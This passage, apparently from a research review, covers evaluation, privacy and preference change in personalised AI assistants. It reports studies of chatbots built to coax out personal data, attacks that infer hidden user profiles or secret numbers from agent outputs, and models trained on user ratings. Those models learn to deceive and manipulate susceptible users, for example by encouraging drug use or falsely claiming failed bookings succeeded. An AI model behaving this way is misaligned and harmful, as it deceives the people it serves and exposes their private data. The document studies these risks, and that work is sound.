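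The annotators' own disagreement limits how much such training can achieve. Researchers commonly measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.31 for the extracted facts, 0.43 for relevance and 0.31 for the answers. If two annotators each accept 58% of the facts and reject the rest, they would agree 51% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.31 means that they agree about 66% of the time. RoBERTa therefore learned a standard that the annotators applied differently.

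The researchers also trained models to predict the ratings of answers, but their predictions correlated with the ratings at only about 0.3. By a standard formula, a fourth annotator like the other three would correlate with their average at about 0.44, so the best model judge, at 0.38, is only slightly worse than another annotator. Imitating annotators more accurately wouldn't solve the problem, because none of them is the user. The person who asked for the translation knows whether they are learning French, and Zhang and colleagues accept that users should ideally judge the answers.

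### A test plan

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant gives better advice on back pain if it asks a few questions first. Each participant brings a real question and answers the assistant's questions. The assistant then writes a personalised answer and a generic one as a control. The control should be the best answer possible without information about this user, such as one written for the average user's preferences. PRISM-X and the earlier test of CAPE both show that a weaker control makes personalisation look better than it is. The two answers should be about equally long, since people may prefer one for its length alone.

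A third answer, written from another participant's profile, is worth adding. If people like it as much as the one written for them, the benefit comes from something other than matching their preferences. All the answers should be new to participants. In UserAlign's study with people, participants may have favoured an answer because they had already chosen it during questioning.

The same user then judges all the answers, unlabelled and in random order. The answers should leave out phrases such as "since you're in a hurry", which would give the personalised answer away. Participants say which answer is best for them, or that they have no preference. They also guess which one the assistant wrote for them, as in PRISM-X, to show whether the blinding worked. The developer should report wins, ties and losses separately, so that readers don't mistake "no better" for "worse". Showing participants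 some of the same answers again later reveals how often they reverse their choices, and no prediction of those choices can be expected to be more consistent than the participants are.

This comparison can't show whether the questions were worth answering, because every participant answered them. The developer needs a second experiment that randomly assigns new users either to answer questions first or to get a generic answer immediately. Suppose each group has 100 people. In the first group, 10 people leave during the questions, and 72% of the rest say the answer solved their problem. In the second, 3 people leave, and 66% of the rest say so. Asking questions looks six percentage points better among those who stayed, but the totals are nearly equal, with about 65 people helped in the first group and about 64 in the second. The developer should also report how much time users spent on the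 questions.

How much time is acceptable depends on the task. Balepur and colleagues found that people would put in more effort for a report that takes minutes to write, but disliked explaining their needs again for every request. The researchers paid participants, who spent about 45 minutes reviewing their profiles. Unpaid users might skip that step, so a test should measure how well the system works for those who do.

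A few weeks later, the developer should contact everyone in the second experiment, including those who left. It could ask whether they did the exercises, whether the pain improved, and whether they had to look for help elsewhere. The first experiment can't provide this evidence because its participants read several answers, and nobody could tell which one made the difference. Finding out whether the assistant has changed what people want requires a separate test.

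Finally, the developer should report results for users whose preferences are far from the average. One way is to divide participants into quarters by how far their preferences are from the average and compare results across the quarters. These preferences should be measured with a separate questionnaire, because the assistant may wrongly record an unusual user's preferences as ordinary. The developer should also report results by age, language and country. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study of how well simulated users stand in for people, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in each group.

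A test with 40 people can reveal only large differences. If 60% of them prefer the personalised answer, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the result could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 people. A random sample will contain few people with unusual preferences, so the developer may have to recruit more of them.

### Satisfaction and perceived alignment

Satisfaction ratings reflect only what users notice, usually right after reading an answer. A patient can be pleased with a reassuring answer that leaves out the symptoms that should send him to a doctor. Kirk and colleagues found that training on preferences made models more sycophantic, more likely to seek a relationship with the user and more long-winded. Participants rewarded these traits in the short term, but the researchers warn that they could be harmful in the long run. When a MyScholarQA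 report highlighted nothing for a request, some users assumed there was nothing to find, although the system may have failed. A test should therefore include checks that don't depend on the user's impression. For example, a physical therapist could review the advice, and the testers could ask the patient to name the warning signs.

Ratings also combine different reasons for liking an answer. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that separates two of them. Value understanding is how far the user thinks the system understands what matters to them, with statements such as "[This system/agent] knows why I prefer a certain action." Value manifestation is how far its actions reflect what matters to them, with statements such as "[This system/agent] led me away from what I wanted." Users rate 13 statements, or six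 in the short version, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The manifestation statements are all negative, so an answer of x counts as 6 − x. Each part's score is the average of its statements, and the overall score is the average of the two parts. Suppose a patient feels that the assistant understands him but rejects its plan. On the short version, he answers 4, 4 and 5 for understanding, which averages 4.33. For manifestation he answers 4, 5 and 4, which become 2, 1 and 2 and average 1.67. His overall score is 3.0, the same as if he had answered 3 to everything. Hegemann and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both parts. Asking this patient more about how he feels would help little, because he objects to the plan.

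The researchers used responses from about 600 people to select the statements, then confirmed the two-part structure with a new sample of 259. In another test, some people saw a travel agent plan a budget trip to London, England, while others saw one that mistakenly chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The two groups' scores differed by 0.96 standard deviations for manifestation and 0.45 for understanding, so the questionnaire can detect an obvious failure.

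The scale may not separate understanding from manifestation as cleanly as the researchers suggest. The understanding statements are all worded positively and the manifestation statements all negatively, and people often respond differently to negative wording whatever the subject. The one positive statement originally in the manifestation part fitted so poorly that the researchers removed it. Participants, all from the United States or the United Kingdom, watched or read prepared scenarios instead of using an assistant for something they cared about. There are no typical scores to compare with, so a developer can use the scale to compare two versions of an assistant but not to declare either one aligned.

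Hegemann and colleagues propose that developers might eventually train models on these scores, but warn that a model could learn to appear to understand users without doing so. For example, an assistant could score higher on the statement "[This system/agent] can put itself in my shoes" by expressing sympathy while giving the same advice. They therefore recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

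## Protecting what users reveal

To get good advice about his back, the patient may have to tell an assistant about his job, his medication and how bad the pain is. An employer, an insurer or an advertiser might also want this information. The table shows who might see it at each stage as it moves through a personalised system.

| Point in the system | What it may contain | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|
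| Question and reply | His injury and how it happened | The company running the assistant, and any outside developer who built the chatbot |
| Inference | His likely age, income or occupation | The same companies, and anyone who later obtains the transcript |
| Storage | Transcripts and his preference profile | Staff, people who share his account, hackers, courts |
| Later prompts and answers | Profile entries chosen for a new request | Anyone who receives an email or booking that the assistant writes for him |
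| Other users' results | Patterns learned partly from his choices | Other users, and anyone who can see public recommendations |
| Business use | Chats used for training or advertising | Human reviewers and, indirectly, advertisers |

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. Far fewer examined what models infer about people or what agents pass on to others, so much of the evidence on these points is recent and comes from single studies.

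### What questions draw out

A chatbot can obtain far more personal information than it needs by asking for it. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three open models with one of four sets of instructions. One set produced an ordinary assistant, and the other three made the chatbot ask for personal information. A blunt version asked openly at every turn, while a help-first version dealt with the user's request before asking. A sympathetic version also offered emotional support, stories about other people and assurances of confidentiality. Participants chose their own topics and learned the study's full purpose only afterwards.

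All three data-seeking versions collected significantly more personal information than the ordinary assistant. The blunt and help-first versions collected the most, but people considered them riskier and often lied to them. Of the 40 participants whose false details the researchers could verify, 33 had talked to one of these two versions. The sympathetic version collected less than these two, but people trusted it as much as the ordinary assistant and were no more likely to report giving it false details.

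More than 90% of people who talked to a data-seeking chatbot disclosed something, compared with 24% of those who received a voluntary form before their chat. This comparison is less informative than the randomised one because, unlike a form, a chatbot can keep asking. The totals also include the false details, so they overstate how much accurate information the blunt and help-first versions collected.

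These results pose a problem for developers of preference elicitation systems, because a good system also asks one question at a time, helps users between questions and responds kindly. Users may not be able to tell such a system from one that collects their data for another purpose. Developers therefore can't treat users' comfort as evidence that the questions are appropriate.

### What a model infers beyond the reply

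People also reveal things that nobody asked about. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work, education, habits or mood. The researchers removed messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then had the open model Llama-3.3-70B guess three traits of 1,057 users from the rest. The accuracies in the table are calculated from the paper's results for each group.

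| Trait | Model's guesses | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age, in four brackets | 52% | 40% |

For at least half of the people whose country or gender the model got right, it needed only the first 5% of their history. However, writing in Portuguese was a strong clue that someone lived in Brazil. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names, so the result for country may partly reflect users mentioning where they live. For gender, the model did only ten points better than calling everyone a man.

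The errors fell mostly on people who didn't match the model's stereotypes. It correctly classified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. In its explanations, it treated technical subjects as a sign that a user was male and fluent English as a sign that a user was American. Removing names and self-descriptions doesn't make a chat history anonymous, but anyone who relies on these guesses will misjudge many people. An assistant that only needs to know whether someone wants plain words should ask them instead of first estimating their age.

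### What users think the assistant remembers

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about assistant memory, using ChatGPT as the main example. Some thought the memory lasted for only one conversation, and others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. A third group thought the assistant picked out or summarised facts and stored them separately, which is closest to how these memories work. Many said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature. Believing that memory ends with the conversation is risky because people may reveal a secret thinking that closing the window erases it.

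Participants wanted to approve memories before the assistant saved them, see which ones it had used in an answer, and choose when it would delete them. Some also wanted separate memories for different purposes. One participant had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Another could delete a memory but doubted that the company would remove it from its database. All 18 participants were between 19 and 27 and most were highly educated, so the interviews identify misunderstandings but can't establish how common they are.

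The doubt about deletion has some basis. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that affect people other than their main user, reports that deletion and access controls didn't always work consistently when several people shared an assistant's memory. Shared accounts could also expose one person's prompts and answers to another, and a shared voice assistant could repeat sensitive information from one user to the next person who spoke to it.

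### What answers give away

An outsider may learn about a user without seeing the profile. Suppose the patient's agent books his travel and always chooses an aisle seat, a short transfer and a hotel with a lift. A travel company that handles several bookings could work out that he has trouble moving.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outsider could learn about a user only by making ordinary requests to the user's agent and observing its answers and actions. In one case, an agent asked about lesser-known places in Iceland suggested photogenic ones, revealing the user's interest in travel photography.

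The researchers scored the outsider's conclusions for accuracy and completeness, using the same formula as coverage in VagueBench. With up to 16 follow-up requests, their method scored 0.62, and the best earlier method scored 0.10. The first answer alone revealed almost nothing. The method did well because it chose each request based on earlier answers, much as an elicitation system chooses its questions. In a smaller test, a fixed list of requests of about the same length scored 0.28, compared with 0.65 for the full method.

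The method also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. It scored 0.50 on average with at most three requests, while the next best method scored 0.18. However, the test used only 20 facts per service, all from invented users, and the researchers had first confirmed that the service had stored each fact. The test therefore doesn't show how much of a real person's profile an outsider could recover.

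Checking each answer for private information was a weak defence because the evidence was spread across several answers. With 16 follow-ups, the outsider's score was still about 65% of its undefended level under one such check and 90% under another. A stricter control compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without the profile, and withheld choices that revealed too much about the user. This reduced the average score to 0.19 but made the agent worse at its tasks. The conflict is hard to avoid because choices that reveal information about users often serve them best.

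A memory can also affect an answer that never mentions it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 facts in one user's profile and had it carry out routine tasks. They then trained a small model to judge from the output whether a fact had been in the prompt. It detected 64% of the present facts but also wrongly reported 32% of the absent ones. A language model that looked for explicit mentions detected 8% of the present facts and wrongly reported 2% of the absent ones.

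The detector's flags would be poor evidence about any one person. If 5 in every 100 users had a certain illness, the detector would flag about 3 of them along with 30 of the healthy users, so only about one flag in ten would be right. At the same low rate of false alarms, the detector found 14% of the facts, compared with 8% for the language model looking for mentions. The experiment covered only one model and one profile.

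The researchers found stronger leakage when models had to keep a number secret. Their trained decoders recovered a secret four-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6's responses to ordinary requests 82% of the time, while two of the eight models tested leaked nothing about numbers of that length. Requests for numbers revealed the most, and open-ended requests revealed almost nothing. Models probably avoid the number they have to protect, so its absence from their responses helps identify it. Stronger instructions to keep the secret made Opus's number easier to recover. Leaving a sensitive fact out of the prompt, if the task doesn't need it, is therefore safer than including it with a warning.

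A memory can be relevant to a request and still be private. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues counted a memory as leaked only if it had no bearing on the request. The patient's operation may be relevant to a letter asking his employer for a better chair, but he may not want his employer to know about it. The system therefore has to consider who will read the answer as well as what the answer is about.

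### What other people's results disclose

Collaborative filtering can expose people to observers who never deal with them or their agents. Many shops display lists of what "customers who bought this item also bought". These lists name nobody, but Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues showed in *You might also like* (2011) that an observer can infer an individual's purchases from changes in them. They used public data from Amazon, Last.fm, LibraryThing and Hunch. Any internet user could do this without breaking into anything.

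Suppose the patient has publicly reviewed three obscure books. One week, a guide to bankruptcy appears in the recommendation lists beside all three. Few people own all three books, so an acquaintance who notices the change can guess that the patient bought the guide. The danger is greatest for unusual items and small communities, because a single purchase hardly affects the list for a bestseller.

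A language model usually writes its answer for one person, so there may be no public list to watch, but other people's data can still enter the prompt. CFRAG, for example, takes documents from similar users. If those documents were private chats, an answer could include a fact from a stranger's medical history. CAPE carries less risk because it uses equations fitted to many profiles and never passes on another user's words.

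*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies recommenders whose prompts contain people's past choices. It concludes from tests on three datasets that an observer can realistically detect whether a particular person's history is in the prompt. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) notes that a history may also be in the training data or a permanent memory, and that a stored history doesn't necessarily enter a given prompt. An auditor therefore has to check the prompt, the training data and the memory separately.

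### What companies do with chats

The company that runs an assistant can see more than any outsider. When Mireshghallah and Li compared policies in September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all trained on free users' chats unless the users opted out. Business customers generally had stronger protection. Until shortly before the comparison, Anthropic had trained only on material that users chose to report. Because these policies change often, builders should check the current terms of every model provider their system depends on.

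The companies also kept chats for very different periods. Anthropic's standard period was 30 days for people who opted out of training and five years for those who didn't. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and it kept chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. OpenAI could hold "temporary" chats for up to 30 days. In May 2025, a US federal court in a lawsuit by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats even if users had deleted them. The court has since ended that requirement for new chats, but the case shows that a court order can stop a company from deleting chats as promised.

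Companies often applied separate rules to feedback. If a ChatGPT user rated a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI could train on the whole conversation even if the user had opted out of training. According to Mireshghallah and Li, choosing the better of two answers had a similar effect. Systems such as UserAlign learn from such choices, so a company running one should tell users before the first comparison what it will keep and whether it will train on it.

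Companies can also use chats to select advertisements. Meta, for example, announced in October 2025 that it would start doing this with conversations with its AI that December. An advertiser can pay the company to reach people with back pain without seeing their chats, but a patient who clicks on the advertisement reveals to the advertiser that he probably has back pain. The advertisements people see can also reveal information about them. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a language model used the advertisements people had seen to infer their age brackets with 41% accuracy, compared with 21% for a guess based on census data.

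In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose and requires them to delete or anonymise it when that purpose ends. Companies need an additional justification to use health data, such as explicit consent. People can ask for a copy of their data, request its deletion in many circumstances, and refuse its use for direct marketing. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA applies to doctors, insurers and companies that handle records for them, but generally not to companies that offer consumer chatbots.

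The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous data, which gives companies a reason to remove names and treat the rest as safe. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that this is often a mistake. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which can include a guess about them, so Zaman and Garimella go too far when they argue that the law offers almost no protection against inferences. But people will find it hard to challenge an inference they don't know a company has made.

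### Collecting and keeping less

The simplest safeguard is for the assistant to ask only questions whose replies could change its answer. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a travel assistant, which may need someone's destination but not unrelated medical information. Even a useful question can often be less precise. If advice about back pain differed only for people over 50, the assistant could ask whether the user was over 50 instead of asking for a date of birth. Designers can also have the assistant weigh the privacy risk of a question against its benefit, so that a sensitive question has to improve the answer more than a harmless one. The assistant should still ask about symptoms of serious illness, but it can use the reply for that one answer and then discard it.

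An expiry date limits how long an entry is exposed to a leak. The note that the patient was in a hurry could expire the same evening, and the one about his injury after three months unless he confirms that his back still hurts. Even after an entry expires, the information may survive in the transcript, in backups, or in other entries that the system inferred from it, so the system has to record where each entry came from and delete all the copies together. Once a developer has trained a model on a chat, deleting the chat doesn't remove its influence on the model.

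Storing a summary instead of the conversation helps protect the user's exact words. Li, Xiao and colleagues cite a test in which summaries reduced the extraction of planted strings by 64% to 76% and kept nearly all the information needed for personalisation. But their own method recovers the meaning of what users said rather than their exact words, so a summary offers much less protection against an observer who can watch what the agent does.

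Separate stores keep information out of tasks that don't need it. Partitioning a single memory doesn't, because the model still receives every entry. If a patient's health entries were in a separate store, the system could write to his employer without loading them, so the letter couldn't reveal them. Separation makes the answer worse when the subjects are connected, as when he asks about a new desk job and his health is relevant. The system could then ask his permission to open the health store.

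Systems with several users also have to keep each person's information separate. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests this by planting private facts in the files an agent works with. The researchers measure how often the agent opens these files and whether the facts end up in the memory stored for that user or for someone else. They use each user's survey responses to decide what counts as private, because people differ in what they want to hide.

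Local processing keeps the profile on the user's phone or computer, where a breach at the company can't expose it. But the largest models don't fit on a phone, so a phone that uses one has to send the company the request and any profile entries needed to answer it. The company sees those entries but not the rest. A smaller model running on the device avoids this but may give worse advice. In either case, outsiders can still learn about the user from the agent's choices.

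### Minimum group sizes and noise

People whose data shape other users' answers need a different kind of protection. One option is to use a pattern only if at least, say, 20 people contributed to it. This stops the system from passing on one person's unusual habit, but changes over time can still reveal an individual's preference. Suppose 12 of the 20 members of a patient group want medical terms defined, and then Maria joins. If the published share rises from 60% to 62%, she must want them defined too, because otherwise it would have fallen to 57%. The group met the minimum both times. Updating the figure only after many people have joined makes it harder to single anyone out.

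Differential privacy adds random noise and provides a formal guarantee. Let D and D′ be any two versions of a dataset that differ in one person's record. A procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

The smaller ε is, the less any one record can affect the result. Suppose an observer knows everyone else's reply and thinks Maria is equally likely to have said yes or no. After seeing the result, the observer can be at most 73% sure of her reply if ε is 1, and 52% sure if ε is 0.1.

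A system can add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε to the number of people who want definitions before publishing it. That is about 1.4 people if ε is 1 and 14 people if ε is 0.1. The table shows the resulting standard deviation in the group's percentage.

| Group size | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 14 points |
| 20 | 7 points | 71 points |

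The noise reduces accuracy only slightly in a large group but can make the figures for a small one useless. Members of small groups already get the least accurate predictions from similar users' data, so strong privacy can make their answers even worse. Publishing more results also weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. Ten counts with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of 1. In 2011, the researchers who studied shopping recommendations wrote on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that existing privacy technologies couldn't guarantee both privacy and acceptable recommendations.

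The guarantee also covers only the step that adds the noise. Salha-Galvan and Xu point out that a model trained with differential privacy can still receive private information later, through a profile, a memory or a connected tool. Adding noise at that stage would defeat the purpose of personalisation, because differential privacy makes a result nearly independent of any one person, and a personalised answer has to depend on the person who asked. The patient's own answers will therefore still reflect what the assistant knows about him, even if noise hides his contribution to other people's answers.

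## Preventing the system from changing what users want

An assistant can earn a high rating by giving the patient with back pain what he wants, or by changing what he wants into something easier to provide. When a system's behaviour changes what a user wants, this is called induced preference change. It isn't always bad, since a good physical therapist also changes what patients want. Some of it is unavoidable, because even a question can change what someone wants.

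### Preferences that form during the questioning

How a question is asked can change the preference a user expresses, but most elicitation methods treat the reply as a measurement of something the user already had in mind. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research showing that this assumption is often wrong. People view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same. They may express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The wording and order of survey questions also affect the answers.

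Choosing can also create a preference, because people often come to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less. This happens mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain, which is also when an assistant tends to ask questions. Suppose the patient has never thought about how much detail he wants and picks the shorter of two answers almost at random. He may then like short answers slightly more and keep picking them until his profile shows a consistent preference. Measuring information gain can't reveal this problem, because the assistant's uncertainty about what he wants falls whether its questions discovered the preference or created it.

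The options an assistant offers can also change what a user wants. If the assistant offers only a daily or a weekly exercise plan, the patient can't say that he would rather see a therapist in person, and he may stop considering it.

Even a neutral question reveals only some of what a person wants. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and general values. In the evening, the patient wants to lie down, but he also wants to get back to work and to be a father who plays with his children. Asking "What would help right now?" brings out the wish to lie down, while asking "What would you like to be able to do in three months?" brings out the others. A designer who picks one of these questions is also deciding which wishes the assistant will act on.

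### Reflection, persuasion, manipulation and drift

The table separates four ways in which an assistant might change what the patient wants.

| Kind of change | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful reflection | Questions or information help the user reach a view of his own, which he would still hold if he knew how he had reached it | Asked what he misses most, he realises that it is lifting his children, and decides to try exercises he had resisted |
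| Persuasion | The system openly argues for a position, and the user can judge the argument on its merits | The assistant recommends exercise, gives its evidence and accepts a refusal |
| Manipulation | Hidden influence exploits a weakness in the user's beliefs, desires or emotions | The assistant plays on his fear of paralysis to sell a paid plan, without mentioning that its owner earns a commission |
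| Unintended drift | Repeated use changes the user, although nobody aimed for the change and training didn't reward it | After months of three-line answers, he loses patience with longer explanations |

The definitions of persuasion and manipulation follow *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), which adds that hidden influence can also push people towards something good for them. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, argues that a robot's influence can be acceptable if it is open, helps people achieve what they themselves want, and lets them refuse once they understand it.

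A single message may not show which kind of influence the assistant is using. "Many people with your injury feel better after a walk" could belong in any row of the table, depending on why the assistant produced it and what it left out. Training can also reward manipulation without anyone at the company intending it.

### How final ratings reward a nudge

Suppose the patient likes brief, practical advice. The assistant can provide that, or it can nudge him towards long nightly conversations about his pain. He doesn't want these now, but he would come to depend on them.

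| What the assistant does | Score from his earlier self | Score from his later self |
|---|---|---|
| Serves his present taste | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Nudges him | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A developer who trains the assistant on ratings given at the end will see 0.9 for nudging the user's taste and 0.7 for serving his present taste. Training reinforces whatever came before the higher rating, so the assistant learns to nudge. It can learn this without planning to manipulate anyone, and the developer sees only that satisfaction has gone up.

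Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. They write θ for everything that affects how a person scores an answer, including tastes, beliefs and emotions, and they let the system's actions change θ. If θ₀ is the person's state at the start and θ_H the state at the end, a designer could add up the scores in at least three ways:

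earlier self: R_θ₀(answer 1) + R_θ₀(answer 2) + …

self at each moment: R_θ₀(answer 1) + R_θ₁(answer 2) + …

later self: R_θ_H(answer 1) + R_θ_H(answer 2) + …

The researchers argue that standard RLHF resembles scoring an answer by the preferences a person has after reading it, because raters judge the answer when it may already have flattered or misled them. Recommender systems trained on clicks are closer to scoring by the preferences a person has at each moment.

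If each answer is scored by the preferences the user has at that moment, the best choice depends on how far ahead the system looks. Suppose the nudge takes one answer, which the patient scores 0.4, and he scores each later answer 0.9. Serving his present taste would score 0.7 per answer. Over two answers, the nudge totals 1.3, less than the 1.4 from serving his present taste. Over three, it totals 2.2 against 2.1, so nudging him scores higher. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple case in which influence permanently changes how a person scores answers. If the changed person would give higher average scores than the unchanged person ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will always do best to change them.

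A system that looks only one answer ahead isn't safe either, because it can take into account the immediate click that clickbait gets but not the later loss of the user's trust. The researchers mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

The scores alone can't show whether the nudge is wrong. If the assistant had nudged the patient towards exercise that he disliked at first and later valued, the table could contain the same four numbers.

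### Whose judgement should count

Letting the earlier self decide rules out the nudge towards nightly conversations, but also the exercise. Carroll and colleagues call this danger reward lock-in. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, then reinforces those ways of thinking even though he would have come to question them. Following the earlier self's wishes can also produce a result the later self dislikes. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant helps a man who longs to be a poet become one, and he hates it.

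The usual argument for relying on the later self's judgment is that it has more experience, but the assistant may have shaped that self. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than continuing to encourage her, leaving her satisfied but eating badly. A compromise between the two selves still requires deciding how much weight each gets. In the patient's case, nudging scores higher whenever the later self gets more than 60% of the weight, but the example gives no basis for choosing the weight.

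A third answer is to ask what the person would endorse after careful reflection with good information. This fits the intuition that exercise is different from dependence, since the patient would probably approve of exercise and regret dependence. But nobody can observe what a person would endorse under those conditions. Someone has to decide what counts as good reflection, and a company could easily choose a definition that favors its own product.

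Kanwal and Tran develop this answer into what they call constructive alignment. The system tries to improve a person's well-being over time, within limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, such as the patient's wish to rest and his wish to play with his children. Another is reflective endorsement, which they write as

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

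where τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's state at the end, D measures how dissatisfied that person is with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will allow. This catches changes that people regret. It wouldn't catch the nudge, because the patient's later self is delighted with it. The approach therefore relies on separate limits on manipulation. Kanwal and Tran call their mathematics a sketch, and a developer would still have to find a way to measure the quantities in it.

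The fourth answer is that no single standard works. Carroll and colleagues compare eight and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals, unambiguous desirability, requires every possible self to consider the system at least as good as not having it:

expected score with the system ≥ expected score without it, for every θ

Suppose both of the patient's selves would score life without the assistant at 0.5. Serving his present taste passes because both selves give it 0.7, but nudging fails because the earlier self gives it only 0.4, which is below 0.5. The nudge towards exercise also fails. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many situations only doing nothing would pass, and Kanwal and Tran criticise this.

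The rule is too strict to decide everything an assistant does, but it works well as a warning. When an action would make things worse by the user's earlier standards, the assistant can explain the conflict and ask for permission. For example, it can ask the patient, "Shall I keep reminding you to exercise on days when you don't feel like it?" This lets him decide in advance how he wants to be influenced. His consent would mean less if the assistant had already spent weeks preparing him to say yes.

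### Models that mislead only susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on users' ratings produces such behaviour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, had it talk to more users, and repeated the process.

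Users had four kinds of conversation with the model. They discussed a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, as they might with a therapist; asked for help with a booking that was going to fail because of a software error; asked whether to try something harmful for the first time; or asked political questions. At first, every user rewarded bad behaviour to some extent. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

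In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. These users' background information suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the smallest share reported, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. The same effect appeared when clues other than the word "gullible" distinguished the two groups.

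Harm on this scale is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user, and would need to read about 150 to cut that chance to 5%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. No version of this filter worked well in every scenario. In the failed-booking scenario, filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned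 to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The judge was worse at spotting this subtler tactic.

Williams and colleagues simulated these users and designed their ratings to be exploitable. They concede that one setting was unrealistic because users who made a harmful choice always had a good experience. The experiment shows what training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are. The researchers reply that a small minority is enough, which is reasonable given the result at 2%.

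They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about whether their answers were correct. Those evaluators were judging facts and computer code, so the study supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that models target vulnerable people. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) later found that safety training can increase or reduce the harm, depending on how designers build the training environment. It also found that exploitable simulated users who wanted encouragement disliked hedging and deflection but liked replies that asked questions, so an assistant that often asks questions isn't necessarily neutral.

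Companies already train on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts when users of the Meta AI chatbot will give a reply a "Love" reaction. The developers combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), this improved results with live users but also pushed the model to exploit the reward. That paper's method predicts several behaviours instead of a single reaction, so that developers can see which one the model is exploiting and penalise it.

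### What changes people's minds

Experiments with people can separate the influence of a conversation from the extra influence of personalising it. The largest is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three studies, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models, most of which tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The table shows how much various changes added to the persuasive effect.

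| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model trained for persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
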